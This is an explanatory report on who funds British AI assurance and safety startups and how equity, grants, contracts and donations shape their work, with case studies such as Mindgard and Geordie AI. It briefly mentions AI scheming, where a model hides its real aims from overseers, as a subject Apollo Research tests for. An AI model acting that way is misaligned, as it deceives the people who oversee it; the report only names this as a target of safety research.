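# Who funds British AI assurance and safety startups, and how the money shapes their work

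## What British AI assurance and safety firms do and what kinds of money they raise

AI assurance is the work of measuring, testing and reporting whether an AI system is trustworthy and works as intended. Companies that build or use AI can do this themselves. When an outside firm does it, it is called third-party assurance. Several hundred companies in Britain sell some form of assurance. A smaller number protect AI systems from attack, or research how the most advanced systems could fail.

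Besides customer fees, these firms get money from five sources: venture capital funds, public agencies that give grants for business innovation, the defence establishment, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body) and philanthropists. These funders want different things and attach different terms to their money, so each may favour different kinds of work. Even a clear pattern would not show whether the money changed what firms do or went to firms already doing that work.

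### Four lines of work

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides the market by product, separating advice, training and procedures from technical tools that test AI systems. Sorting the work by who wants it and why is more useful for understanding funding, and gives four categories.

A compliance product is software or a service that helps a customer show that it meets a law, standard or internal policy on AI. Holistic AI sells such software, and DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) lists Starling Bank and Unilever among its customers.

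A security product finds or blocks attacks on a customer's AI systems. Mindgard, which came out of Lancaster University, sells automated red-teaming software that attacks a customer's AI models so that the customer can find weaknesses before someone hostile does.

Defence work is research, testing or tools that the armed forces, defence research bodies or intelligence agencies pay for. Advai, which develops methods for testing AI, has worked with the Ministry of Defence through the Defence and Security Accelerator, a body that funded small firms' ideas for defence. Defence buyers expect assurance to cover a lot. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that requires a system to do everything its supplier promises and nothing it should not, to fit the values of the organisation that deploys it, and to be lawful in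 that particular setting.

Safety research is work on how advanced AI systems fail or could be made safe. Researchers publish or share this work rather than building it for one buyer. Apollo Research, in London, tests advanced models for scheming, where a model hides its real aims from its overseers.

One firm can do several of these things. techUK's *DSIT Secretary of State Announces RTA AI Assurance Initiative* (2024), a notice from the technology trade association, names both Advai and Holistic AI as assurance suppliers. DSIT's security study lists the same two firms among specialists in the security of AI. This overlap makes the industry hard to count, and a firm can shift towards one line of work or another as its funding changes.

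### Why the official counts differ

DSIT counts 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK. Only 84 are specialised companies that sell assurance as a core part of their business. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that offer assurance as part of a wider business, and 33 are "in-house adopters", companies that use AI and do their own assurance work. Together the 524 firms employ an estimated 12,572 people and produce £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it.

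The specialised companies are 16% of the firms and account for £0.36 billion, or about 36%, of the value added. That averages over £4 million each, which is surprisingly high for a group that DSIT describes as mostly very small, small and medium-sized businesses. A few larger companies probably produce much of it. Specialised firms and developers employ 96% of the assurance workforce. The other 4%, about 500 people, are spread over 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, or between two and three people per firm. Many of the 524 firms therefore have a small assurance team and do not depend on assurance to survive.

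Frontier Economics, a consultancy, made the estimates for DSIT. A notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register of contracts, records a £159,725 award to Frontier for work under the government's AI assurance programme, very likely this study. Frontier sorted suppliers into the four groups above. According to DSIT's later security study, the count of 84 specialists is based on broad terms such as "AI assurance", "AI governance" and "responsible AI". Frontier's report, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, describes the £1.01 billion as the contribution of AI assurance "activities", which suggests that Frontier tried to exclude diversified firms' other work. The numbers are still rough. For example, DSIT puts London's share of suppliers between 47% and 69%.

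The figures also exclude charities, universities and research institutes, on the grounds that they do not provide commercial services. That is reasonable in a market study, but it leaves out much of the safety research, and therefore a good part of what philanthropists fund.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a third number, "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms", and credits it to DSIT's 2024 analysis. The minister's foreword to the same document repeats the 524, and the government did not explain the difference. No combination of the four groups adds up to 161, so the number must come from a different breakdown of the data. It may leave out foreign companies with British offices, but that is a guess.

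Other official studies counted different groups of companies. For its security study, DSIT hired the research firm Perspective Economics, which shortlisted 303 companies and used a language model to read the websites of the 268 that had usable ones. It found 108 that clearly offered security for AI systems, and 66 of those were active in the UK. Only 14 specialised in it. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) used a much broader category. It tagged 15% of 5,862 AI companies, nearly 900, with "AI assurance", but a company could earn the tag by developing or applying assurance as one activity among many.

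DSIT compares its 84 specialised companies with the 17 found by an earlier study of the AI sector, and concludes that the market has grown significantly. It probably has, but some of the increase may come from a different method of counting, since the two figures are from separate studies.

The 84 companies and the 14 security specialists, some of which may appear in both counts, matter most for a question about funding because their survival depends on selling assurance or security for AI. A bank, a large consultancy or an AI developer can pay for its assurance team out of other income, so outside funders have little influence over that team.

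### Four legal forms of money

Money can enter a company in four legal forms, and the form matters as much as the sum.

Equity investors buy part of the company. Their shares usually carry voting rights and often come with a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. The company keeps whatever it invents. The money normally arrives in one payment when the deal closes, or in a few instalments if the investor wants to see progress first. If the company changes direction, it doesn't have to return the money. Investors may welcome the change if they think the new product will sell better, and if they dislike it they can object on the board or decline to invest again. About half of the 14 security specialists in DSIT's study had raised outside investment, totalling over £82 million.

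A grant pays for a project the funder wants done. The funder receives reports and often a public result, while the firm usually keeps ownership of what it makes. For example, the UK government says DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded over £500,000 to four teams to develop ways of auditing AI systems for bias, and that the teams' solutions are now publicly available. Public agencies commonly pay in arrears, so the firm spends its own money first and then claims back a percentage. The firm covers the rest itself, as match funding. It needs the funder's permission to change the project, and if it makes changes without permission, the funder can stop paying and may reclaim money already paid.

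Under a contract, the buyer purchases a specified piece of work at an agreed price, due by an agreed date. The Contracts Finder notice for Frontier's contract, for example, gives a start date of 29 November 2023 and an end date of 22 March 2024, less than four months later. Who owns the results depends on the terms. A customer might own the report on its chatbot while the testing firm keeps the software that produced it. The buyer pays on delivery or as agreed stages are delivered. A firm that changes direction must still deliver the agreed work, or the buyer can refuse to pay and claim damages.

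A donation is money given without shares or a purchased service in return. Philanthropic foundations often call their donations "grants", so people confuse them with public grants, but a foundation may ask for far less paperwork than a public agency and will often pay in advance. The recipient normally owns its results, though it sometimes promises to publish them. If its plans change, it can still spend an unrestricted donation on anything within its general purposes. It must spend a restricted donation on the purpose the donor named, ask for permission to use it differently, or return what is left.

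Each of the five sources tends to use one of these forms. Venture funds buy equity, innovation agencies and AISI give grants, and defence bodies mostly sign contracts. Philanthropists donate, although some also buy shares.

### The same £300,000 in each form

Suppose a small firm wants to spend a year building a tool that tests chatbots for bias, and can get £300,000 in any of the four forms. That is small for an equity deal; the UK government puts the average deal for companies that work wholly on AI at about £5.9 million in 2024. But the £300,000 is larger than Frontier's contract and more than double the average award in the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

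As equity, the £300,000 might buy 10% of the company, which values the whole at £3 million after the deal. The company owes no repayments or interest. If it issues no more shares and later sells for £10 million, the investor gets £1 million. Venture investors usually negotiate the right to get their original money back first, so if the company sells for only £1 million, the investor would get £300,000 rather than £100,000, and the founders and staff would share the remaining £700,000. If the company fails and has nothing left after paying its debts, the investor gets nothing.

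A grant of £300,000 that covers 70% of costs supports a project costing about £428,600 (300,000 ÷ 0.7). The firm must find the other £128,600 and cover its costs until each grant payment arrives. If it spends evenly over four quarters and claims at the end of each, it spends about £107,100 a quarter and gets £75,000 back. Just before the last payment arrives, it has spent about £203,600 more than it has received. In return for the grant, the firm owes the funder the agreed work, honest accounts of its spending and any publication the terms require.

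Under a fixed-price contract, the firm must deliver the finished tool whatever it costs to build. On a £300,000 contract, the firm makes a profit of £60,000 if the work costs £240,000 and loses £40,000 if it costs £340,000.

A firm that accepts a donation restricted to the project must make an honest attempt at it and usually report to the donor. If the tool doesn't work, the donor can't reclaim the money already spent on it.

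The differences are greatest when the firm changes its plans. Suppose that after six months it sees more demand for a security product and wants to drop the bias tool. Half the contract price is due at the midpoint, and the firm has spent half the donation.

| Form | Position after six months | What the firm owes if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | £300,000 received | Nothing, though the investor keeps the 10% and any votes or vetoes |
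| 70% grant | £150,000 received, about £214,300 spent | It loses the remaining £150,000 unless the funder agrees to the change, and may have to repay some of the rest |
| Fixed-price contract | £150,000 received | The finished tool, or else the loss of the second £150,000 and possibly damages |
| Restricted donation | £300,000 received, £150,000 spent | The unspent £150,000, unless the donor agrees to the new purpose |

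Equity leaves a firm freest to change what it works on, but the investor still needs the company to become valuable, so a firm that moved towards unpaid safety research would find the change hard to justify to its board. An unrestricted donation would let it do that research without anyone expecting a profit.

Firms combine these forms of funding, sometimes because they have to. The £128,600 of match funding usually can't come from a second public grant, because public funders tend to cap the share of a project that public money can cover. A firm without profits or donors will probably raise it from investors, so a public grant for a bias tool can depend on the firm first selling shares.

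## The case for venture capital and paying customers

Some people in AI safety think selling shares is the best way to fund this work, even for a firm that doesn't need to find match funding. They concede that markets price safety badly, because a company that cuts corners often leaves other people to bear the harm. But they argue that a company with paying customers learns faster, raises more money and reaches more users than a charity or university group working on the same problem.

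Startups get feedback from revenue. A customer who pays for a testing tool has decided it is worth more than the other things the money could buy. A research group, however, can carry on for years by persuading grant-makers and fellow researchers that its idea is good, even if nobody who runs AI systems would use the result. A company that misjudges what people need runs out of money and visibly fails, whereas few people notice when researchers make the same mistake and their papers go unread.

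Private capital is also far larger than philanthropy, and it arrives faster. Supporters of for-profit safety work put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. They point out that one AI start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety donors give in a year. The British sums are smaller. Tech Nation's *UK AI Sector Spotlight 2025* (2025) puts venture investment in British AI start-ups at $4.3 billion in 2024, nearly a quarter of which went to the self-driving company Wayve. Still, a British firm with a good business case can approach dozens of funds, while a charity that loses its main donor may find few others.

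Supporters also think products can reach people whom papers don't, because an executive can buy a security tool without reading any research or having a view on the risks of advanced AI. Supporters compare AI systems to card payments, where a bank releases the money but card networks and payment processors also catch fraud. A request to an AI system likewise passes through several companies' software, and each company could add a check. Governments can also require a safety measure more easily once someone sells it.

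Sales are strong evidence that a product solves a problem the buyer has, but much weaker evidence that it protects anyone else. A bank will pay to stop its chatbot leaking customers' data, because a leak would hurt the bank. It has little reason to pay for research on whether future models might deceive their overseers. So revenue is a better guide to the value of security and compliance products than to the value of safety research.

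### How venture returns set a firm's direction

A venture fund spreads its money over a few dozen young companies and expects most to disappoint. The Seattle venture firm Tola Capital planned to invest its $230 million third fund in 25 to 30 start-ups, according to GeekWire's *Why this enterprise software investor is bullish on AI*.

A hypothetical fund invests $10 million in each of 20 companies, $200 million in all. Ten fail completely, and seven return only the $70 million invested in them. To double its money, the fund needs another $330 million from the last three. That is $110 million each, or eleven times the original investment. Nobody knows in advance which three companies will do this, so the fund looks for that potential in every company it backs.

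The same arithmetic applies to a single company, again with illustrative figures. An investor pays $30 million for 20%, which values the company at $150 million (30 ÷ 0.20). For a tenfold return, the stake must be worth $300 million and the whole company $1.5 billion. If a buyer would pay ten times yearly sales, the company needs sales of $150 million a year. It will probably need more, because later share issues shrink the first investor's stake. If the 20% falls to 15%, the company must be worth $2 billion and sell $200 million a year.

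Those are very large numbers for this industry. DSIT estimates that Britain's 14 AI security specialists had combined revenue of £68.6 million. To reach $150 million (about £111 million at mid-2026 exchange rates), a single company would have to sell over one and a half times as much. A value of $1.5 billion is also rare, as Tech Nation lists only 23 AI companies founded in Britain that have ever reached $1 billion.

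The number of customers matters as much as the sales. A company that charges each customer $150,000 a year needs 1,000 of them to reach $150 million. A company that tests only the most advanced models might have five possible customers, and each would have to pay $30 million a year. Manual audits are also a poor fit for venture capital. An audit firm has to hire more people to sell more, so buyers usually pay a lower multiple of its sales. At two times sales, it would need $750 million a year to be worth the same $1.5 billion. Venture investors therefore have good reason to favour software that a thousand companies can use with little adjustment.

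Geordie AI, a London company whose software tracks and restricts companies' AI agents, is a real example with similar numbers. It raised $30 million in May 2026. *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’* (Kahn, 2026) used company filings to estimate its valuation at about $180 million, at which the new investors would have bought about 17% of the company. A tenfold return would require a value of $1.8 billion and, on the same assumptions as before, $180 million in yearly sales. At $150,000 a year per customer, Geordie would need 1,200 customers, and it had roughly 30. It plans to spend the money mainly on engineers and American sales staff, as one would expect from these figures.

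The pressure depends on the price investors pay. Someone who invests when a company is worth $10 million makes about ten times their money if it sells for $100 million. Someone who invests at $150 million would at best get their money back from the same sale, and would probably vote against it. A firm that raises a small seed round therefore has a wider range of outcomes its investors would accept than one that raises a large Series A.

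### Mindgard's three rounds

Mindgard has moved up this scale. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, reported in September 2023 that IQ Capital, a venture firm in London and Cambridge, and Lakestar had invested £3 million in Mindgard's seed round, about a year after the company was founded. According to Lancaster University, intelligence organisations already used the company's software, and the investment was meant to bring it to businesses. Mindgard had received public money before the seed round. The university lists Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, among Mindgard's supporters, along with a research council scheme for putting academic work to use.

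In December 2024 Mindgard (2024) announced an $8 million round led by .406 Ventures, a Boston fund. Atlantic Bridge and Willowtree Investments joined, and both seed investors invested again. The company said it would spend the money on research and development and on expanding into the United States. It also hired a head of product and a head of marketing.

Mindgard (2026) announced its third round, of $30 million, in August 2026. The American fund Album VC led the round, Karma Ventures was the other new investor, and four earlier backers returned. This time Mindgard said it would spend the money on product, engineering, sales and marketing. It said its customers included many of the Fortune 2000, in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming and other industries.

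Over three years, Mindgard went from talking about customers in intelligence organisations to talking about customers in large companies. The change suits a venture-backed firm, because there are thousands of large companies and few intelligence agencies. But Mindgard was already planning to sell to businesses when it raised its first £3 million, and that plan may have attracted investors. Press releases are also weak evidence of how a company spends its money, since firms write them partly to impress customers.

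Venture-funded companies can still publish research when publication helps sales. Mindgard, for example, shares some of its findings. It says people have used its software to find and publicly disclose over 150 serious vulnerabilities in widely used AI products, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor. These disclosures help people who will never pay Mindgard, and they also advertise its product. Mindgard adds what it learns to a knowledge base that competitors can't use.

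### Safe Intelligence, AI Score and Holistic AI

Safe Intelligence, a spinout from Imperial College London, makes software that checks whether a model still gives correct results when its inputs vary. It raised £4.15 million in a seed round in February 2025. Amadeus Capital Partners led the round, joined by OTB Ventures and Vsquared Ventures, according to UKTN's *Imperial spinout building AI model testing system raises £4m*. Amadeus values assurance because it lets companies use more AI. One of its partners said that banks and insurers were keeping complex models away from customers and regulated work because they feared the models weren't robust.

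AI Score sells a platform that tracks and controls how a company's staff and AI agents use AI. In September 2026, Tech.eu's *UK startup AI Score raises $5.4M* (2026) reported a seed round led by the London fund Fuel Ventures. It followed a $1 million round in November 2025. In *UK AI startup AI Score raises $5.4m to build the governance platform*, published on Fuel's own website, Levada says the company will spend the money on its platform and sales. Its customers include a large London law firm and a FTSE 250 company. Levada also reports that revenue grew 6.7 times in the first half of 2026 but doesn't give a starting figure. AI Score launched in 2025, so it could have grown that fast from a handful of contracts.

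Holistic AI's funding is harder to establish. Mozilla Ventures (2024) announced an investment in March 2024 without giving the sum. Mozilla's fund began with $35 million and invests for social effect as well as profit. Tola Capital also invested, and GeekWire names Holistic AI among the first companies in Tola's $230 million fund. Pulse 2.0's *Tola Capital* puts the fund's usual cheques at $1 million to $4 million for a seed round and $5 million to $15 million for a Series A or B. Tola therefore probably invested between $1 million and $15 million. These figures are too imprecise to rank Holistic AI against the other firms.

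| Firm | Date | Round | Investors named first | Stated use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard | September 2023 | £3m seed | IQ Capital and Lakestar | Bringing the platform to businesses |
| Mindgard | December 2024 | $8m | .406 Ventures | Research and development, American expansion |
| Safe Intelligence | February 2025 | £4.15m seed | Amadeus Capital Partners | Not stated |
| Geordie AI | May 2026 | $30m Series A | Balderton Capital | Engineering, American sales |
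| Mindgard | August 2026 | $30m Series A | Album VC | Product, engineering, sales, marketing |
| AI Score | September 2026 | $5.4m seed | Fuel Ventures | Platform development, sales |

### Whether investors prefer security to compliance

The largest rounds in the table went to firms that sell security. Mindgard and Geordie raised $60 million (about £44 million) between them in 2026. That is more than half of what DSIT's 14 security specialists had raised in total by late 2024.

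DSIT's figures also show that most of the investment is recent, with £68 million of the specialists' £82 million raised since the start of 2022. (DSIT says in one place that seven of the 14 specialists had raised money and in another that eight had.) Harmonic Security, which protects companies' data when staff use generative AI, had raised about £20 million and Mindgard over £9 million, together more than a third of the total. The recent rate of about £23 million a year was still well under 1% of venture investment in British AI.

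DSIT has no matching figure for compliance products, so its data don't show whether investors prefer security. DSIT also counts Holistic AI as a security specialist, so the £82 million may include investment in compliance software. Over a quarter of the security providers whose websites DSIT's researchers analysed also mention AI governance and compliance.

At seed stage, investors in these few firms put about as much money into compliance as into security. AI Score raised $5.4 million, more than Mindgard's £3 million and not far below the $6.5 million Geordie raised in 2025. BusinessCloud reports that Enzai, a Belfast firm selling AI governance software, raised £3.2 million. The gap appears at Series A, where both $30 million rounds went to security firms, though AI Score may be too young to have raised a Series A round.

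There are reasons to expect that later-stage investors really do prefer AI security companies. Large companies already have security departments with budgets, and an attack costs them money whether or not any law applies. Investors also know the security business. DSIT found £828 million of investment in British specialists in ordinary software security between 2019 and 2024, ten times the figure for AI security, though one company, Snyk, accounts for about £400 million of it. Startups can also be sold, as when Protect AI bought the British firm behind Huntr, which pays people for finding flaws in AI software.

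Firms have an incentive to sell both security and compliance. Geordie calls its product a "security and governance" platform, and Mindgard offers a free checklist on its website for following the EU's AI Act and two voluntary standards. A firm can raise money as a security company and still win customers who are mainly worried about compliance, so the label on its funding round is a poor guide to what it does.

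### British and American investors

Mindgard's rounds suggest that British funds make the first investment and American funds make the larger ones. British funds also led the seed rounds of Safe Intelligence and AI Score. The same split appears in Tech Nation's ranking of investors in British AI companies, where the ten most active investors in seed and Series A rounds are all British and foreign investors appear only in the later stages.

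Geordie doesn't fit this pattern, because its earlier backers included two American funds, General Catalyst and Ten Eleven Ventures, and the British fund Balderton then led the $30 million round. Tola, another American investor, also backed Holistic AI early. Even at later stages, British investors make up eight of the ten most active on Tech Nation's list for Series B and C rounds, and seven of the ten for rounds after that. These lists rank investors by the number of rounds they joined, not the amount they invested, so they can't show what share of the money is foreign.

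The names of funding rounds make the comparison even harder. Tech Nation treats rounds of $4 million to $15 million as Series A and $15 million to $40 million as Series B. Mindgard and Geordie each called their round a Series A, but by that standard both were the size of a Series B.

Investors in the two countries look for much the same things. Tola's managing director, Sheila Gulati, asks founders what they have invented, how deep their team's expertise is and how resilient the team is, and looks for people going after "this massive market". IQ Capital says that every company it backs has shown the potential to dominate its market worldwide. A partner at Album VC thinks Mindgard can define its category, and Fuel's founder hopes AI Score will lead its own. This similarity is unsurprising, because all of these investors need the kind of return calculated above. IQ Capital writes cheques starting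 at $1 million and going up to $50 million for its best companies, a wider range than Tola's.

### Whether American money moves firms to America

Only three of the 23 British-founded AI companies that reached $1 billion have relocated to the United States, according to Tech Nation. One of them is Snyk, a security company now based in Boston. Still, a common worry is that American investors pull British companies across the Atlantic, taking jobs, tax revenue and expertise with them. In Tech Nation's survey of 100 leaders of British AI companies, one in three was considering moving their headquarters abroad, almost all of them to the United States, mainly for better access to funding and a larger market.

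Mindgard is a useful test because its plans are on record. When the Boston fund invested in December 2024, the company planned to open a Boston office with senior staff and keep research and engineering in London, according to Digital Watch's *Mindgard secures funding to tackle AI vulnerabilities*. It had about 15 employees at the time. Less than ten months later, Mindgard (2025) announced that it had set up an American headquarters in Boston and hired James Brear, who had run several security companies, as chief executive. Peter Garraghan, the founder and a professor at Lancaster, became chief science officer.

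Mindgard announced its 2026 round from Boston. UKTN's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises £22m to scale AI security platform* describes headquarters in London and Boston, and Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* also places the firm in both cities. Garraghan still directs a security laboratory at the university, and Mindgard still presents its research as Lancaster's. So part of the company's leadership is now in America, but the plan to keep research in Britain may well have held. Mindgard's announcements don't include staff numbers for each country, which would settle the question.

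Holistic AI may have moved further. Companies House's *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED* shows that the founders registered the company in Britain in October 2020, and lists an office in Soho. The OECD's *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform* describes the business as headquartered in the United States, with offices in Palo Alto and London. Both can be true, since a British company can belong to a group with its head office elsewhere. Tola's investment fits the worry about American money, but the order of events is too unclear to show that it caused a move.

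Geordie is the best evidence that an investor's nationality isn't the main reason British startups turn to the American market. A British fund led its largest round, but the company has an office in New York and plans to spend much of the money on selling to Americans. Any firm that needs a thousand large customers will probably look for many of them in the United States, whoever owns its shares. An American investor may speed this up by introducing the firm to customers and executives. Replacing American money with British money would probably change less than people hope, unless the British investors were content with a smaller company.

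### The objection that safety companies drift

Critics of for-profit safety work also say that companies founded to make AI safer tend to abandon that purpose. Their main example is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now develops some of the most advanced models. Investors need returns, so if the original safety product sells slowly, the firm will look for something that sells faster. A company that tests models for dangerous behaviour could find that developers would pay more for help improving the models' performance.

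Supporters accept that many safety start-ups will drift into other markets, but they don't think this counts against the whole approach. They say Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, though they admit its overall effect is disputed. They don't know of enough other cases to call drift a pattern. They add that research groups face their own pressures, such as having to publish in prestigious venues and please donors, and that a company is sometimes right to change course because its first idea was bad.

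The lack of other cases isn't very reassuring, because most of these companies are only a few years old and haven't yet faced investors who want their money back. The deeper problem is that the last point relies on customer demand as a sign of what safety needs, despite the concession that markets price safety badly. When a firm drops a product that nobody wanted, we can't tell from its revenue whether the market corrected a mistake or ended work that would mostly have protected people other than the buyer.

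By some estimates, AI safety gets about one dollar for every 250 spent on making AI more capable. Supporters also argue that such a small field should try approaches that could do a lot of good, even if some of them backfire. That is a fair reason to accept that some companies will fail, but a weaker reason to accept that some will drift from safety into building more capable models, since those companies add to capability spending.

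The British firms here offer little evidence either way. Mindgard has sold security since its first round, so its new customers and new chief executive don't show a change of purpose. Apollo Research, which started in safety research, would be a better test, as would firms with mission-minded investors, who buy shares partly for a company's effect on AI risk.

Some critics worry even about companies that keep to their purpose. They welcome the way unreliability slows AI development, and think every tool that makes AI more dependable helps developers go faster. Supporters answer that money and national security drive the race between developers, which would continue with or without better safety tools. That may be true of the companies building the most advanced models, but it is less convincing for the banks and insurers that Amadeus described, which were holding back because they didn't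 trust their models. If Safe Intelligence succeeds, these firms will hand more decisions to AI, and their customers will depend on Safe Intelligence's tests being right.

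## The case for public grants that build an assurance market

Supporters of public grants argue that venture investors, who back products that somebody will buy, won't fund useful work that no single firm would pay for. Suppose a reliable method for testing medical chatbots would cost £400,000 to develop and would be worth £100,000 to each of ten assurance firms. Together they would gain £1 million, but no firm would spend £400,000 to get £100,000 back, especially if its competitors could then copy the method for free. A public agency could pay for the method and let all ten firms use it.

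The UK government makes a broader version of this argument in its September 2025 roadmap, which lists four things holding the market back. One is quality. Technical standards are still developing, and buyers can't easily tell a good assurance firm from a bad one. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Another is a shortage of skills. Few people know enough about machine learning, law and auditing to do the work. Firms mostly train their own auditors and may then lose them to competitors.

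Customers also withhold information. An assurance firm may need to see a system's training data or inner workings, but the customer may fear leaking commercial secrets. Finally, AI developers and assurance firms have few places to do research together, and the government says market incentives to invest in new methods are weak.

Only one of the roadmap's four actions funds new tools, through an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The other three rely on a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT. The consortium will write a code of ethics, define the skills that assurance staff need, and work out what information customers should share. BCS announced the start of that work in June 2026 in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

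The government also predicts that assurance could add £18.8 billion a year to the economy by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to using AI. Reaching that from £1.01 billion in 2024 would take growth of about 30% a year. The forecast slightly weakens the case for subsidy, since private investors normally want a share of a market growing that fast, and they are already backing AI security firms. The government's argument is stronger for shared methods and training, which investors have little reason to fund.

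### Seed grants and prizes

The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, had published a larger plan in July 2024. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) argued that firms hold back because they don't know what the law will require, which tools customers will need, or whether enough people will buy them. It proposed that AISI spend £10 million of its existing budget on seed grants for early-stage tools and give the firms free public computing time.

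They also proposed £50 million for prizes, milestone payments and similar schemes that pay only when a firm achieves a set goal. One possible £10 million prize would reward ways for an auditor to prove facts about a model without seeing private data. For example, the auditor might show that a developer had kept sensitive information out of the training data. Private donors would add to the public money, perhaps £500,000 for a £1 million prize.

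Prizes appeal to governments because taxpayers don't pay for failures and officials don't have to pick the winner in advance. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways point to NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, which awarded $2 million and led to $20 million of investment. But a firm has to fund its own work until it wins. A firm that spends £400,000 pursuing a £1 million prize, with an even chance of success, gains £100,000 on average, but half the time it loses £400,000, which could bankrupt a small company. With a grant covering 70% of the same costs, it would risk only £120,000. Paying part of the prize at milestones reduces this problem.

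Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expect start-ups to compete anyway, because large companies have safer ways to make money. They admit that nobody can guarantee small firms will win.

Their estimate of the market is hard to believe. It comes from Juniper Ventures, an investor, which projects that worldwide sales of assurance technology will rise from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Sales would have to more than double every year. The case for a few prizes doesn't depend on this estimate, though it would affect how much the government should spend. The plan also called for mandatory safety standards within three years, which would create customers as well as tools.

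### How an Innovate UK competition works

Innovate UK, part of the national research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), awards many of its grants through competitions. Its *Frontier AI Discovery* competition, which opened in April 2026, followed the usual steps. Innovate UK published a scope listing the subjects it would fund and the kinds of project it wouldn't. Applicants had eight weeks to submit a plan and a budget. Innovate UK rejects plans outside the scope, and assessors score the rest.

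The budget can include only costs the rules allow, and Innovate UK pays up to 70% of them for a small firm, 60% for a medium-sized one and 50% for a large one. In this competition, a charity or research organisation doing non-commercial work could claim all of these costs. Subcontractors had to be in the UK and could account for no more than 30% of the costs.

Winners learned the result in July and could start in October, once Innovate UK had approved their grant offer letters. A firm that began applying on the opening day therefore waited five and a half months to start a project that could last at most three.

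Innovate UK requires every organisation it funds to do the work in Britain and to plan to exploit the results in or from Britain. A firm could meet the second requirement by planning to sell a testing tool to American banks from a London office. These conditions may help to keep research in Britain, but they don't stop a firm from looking for customers or investors abroad.

### TAIBOM and other awards

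TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) is an example of a larger grant. A bill of materials is a list of parts, here the data, models and software that make up an AI system. The project aims to identify each version of a system precisely and attach claims about its security or bias, so that buyers can check that the system they use is the one somebody tested.

UKRI's *TAIBOM*, an entry in the public register of research grants, lists a grant of £740,263 to the lead firm, NquiringMinds, covering almost exactly 70% of its £1,057,520 costs. The firm had to find the other £317,257 itself, which is more than a tenth of Mindgard's seed round. Copper Horse, a smaller partner, had costs of £222,173 and a grant of £155,521, so it had to find £66,652.

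Grants covered all of the listed costs of the University of Oxford (£67,297) and TechWorksHub (£159,080). Public money paid for about £1.12 million of the £1.51 million total cost. The register lists no costs or grants for the two remaining partners, BSI Standards and BAE Systems Surface Ships, so they probably covered their own costs.

For a time the government ran a programme for projects like this. In early 2024 it announced £19 million for 21 projects on trusted and responsible AI, an average of about £900,000 each.

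Other assurance firms have received public grants. Advai received one for testing computer vision (UKRI reference 10065751) and has a partnership with the University of York. Innovate UK supported Mindgard before its first venture round. Both firms also had other funding, Advai from defence contracts and Mindgard later from venture capital.

### Whether short projects suit firms with other income

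That pattern fits a common objection to these grants, that short, partly funded projects suit firms that already have other income. Two more Innovate UK competitions, both from 2026, help to test it. *AI Champions* was open only to small and medium-sized businesses. *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* funded groups of organisations to build data for testing AI models, and no partner could account for more than 70% of a project's costs, which limited what one firm could receive.

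| 2026 competition | Project costs | Length | Largest grant to one small firm | What that firm must find | Chance of success quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Discovery | £25,000 to £50,000 | Up to 3 months | £35,000 | £15,000 | 2% |
| AI Champions | £150,000 to £250,000 | 3 to 6 months | £175,000 | £75,000 | 2% |
| Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets | £500,000 to £750,000 | 6 to 12 months | £367,500 | £157,500 | 10% |

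Most firms could find £15,000 for a Discovery project, but NquiringMinds needed 21 times as much for TAIBOM. A sum of £50,000 might pay two or three engineers for three months, and the firm needs another way to pay them before and after.

The low odds of winning are a bigger problem. Suppose an application takes £3,000 of staff time. With a 2% chance of success, a firm would spend an average of £150,000 on applications for each grant it won, and the grant is worth £35,000 at most. Applying makes sense only if the firm thinks its chances are much better than average, or if it really wants what follows the grant.

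Discovery winners can apply for a second phase, with projects costing £5 million to £10 million, although Innovate UK still needed approval for that spending. Large organisations must contribute 30% to 40% of each second-phase project's costs, and universities and other academic bodies 20% to 30%. A small assurance firm would therefore need both kinds of partner. The second phase of AI Champions is easier for a small firm to manage, with projects costing up to £1 million and lasting up to a year.

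The state has good reasons to pay only part of a project's cost. Subsidy law limits what it can give a company, and a firm that has to spend its own money is more likely to drop a weak idea. But requiring firms to pay the rest favours those with cash. A start-up without a rich investor may have to give up a good project, while a start-up with one can match a grant for a mediocre project. Innovate UK also refuses applicants in financial difficulty, which may exclude some start-ups that are running out of money.

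So the objection is mostly right. Larger projects need a lot of match funding, and the small ones are too short and too hard to win for a firm to plan around.

### Named industries and open research

Critics also say that public grants favour tools for particular industries over open research. The evidence supports the part about industries. Discovery and AI Champions had four themes: health, advanced materials, defence and "fundamental AI". The benchmarking competition covered only the first two. The UK government says its assurance fund will focus on the eight sectors in its industrial strategy. Even the Fairness Innovation Challenge chose one team each for healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

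Assurance isn't one of Innovate UK's four themes. A firm could try to fit its work under defence, where the priorities include "secure and robust AI", or under fundamental AI, which includes methods for explaining a model's decisions. The work would still have to meet the definition of frontier AI in these two competitions, which requires record performance or a new capability, and the advance must come from a model's design, training or core algorithms. A firm whose tool finds faults in other companies' models would struggle to qualify. These grants seem designed mainly for firms that build AI, so an assurance firm might have to start building AI to get one.

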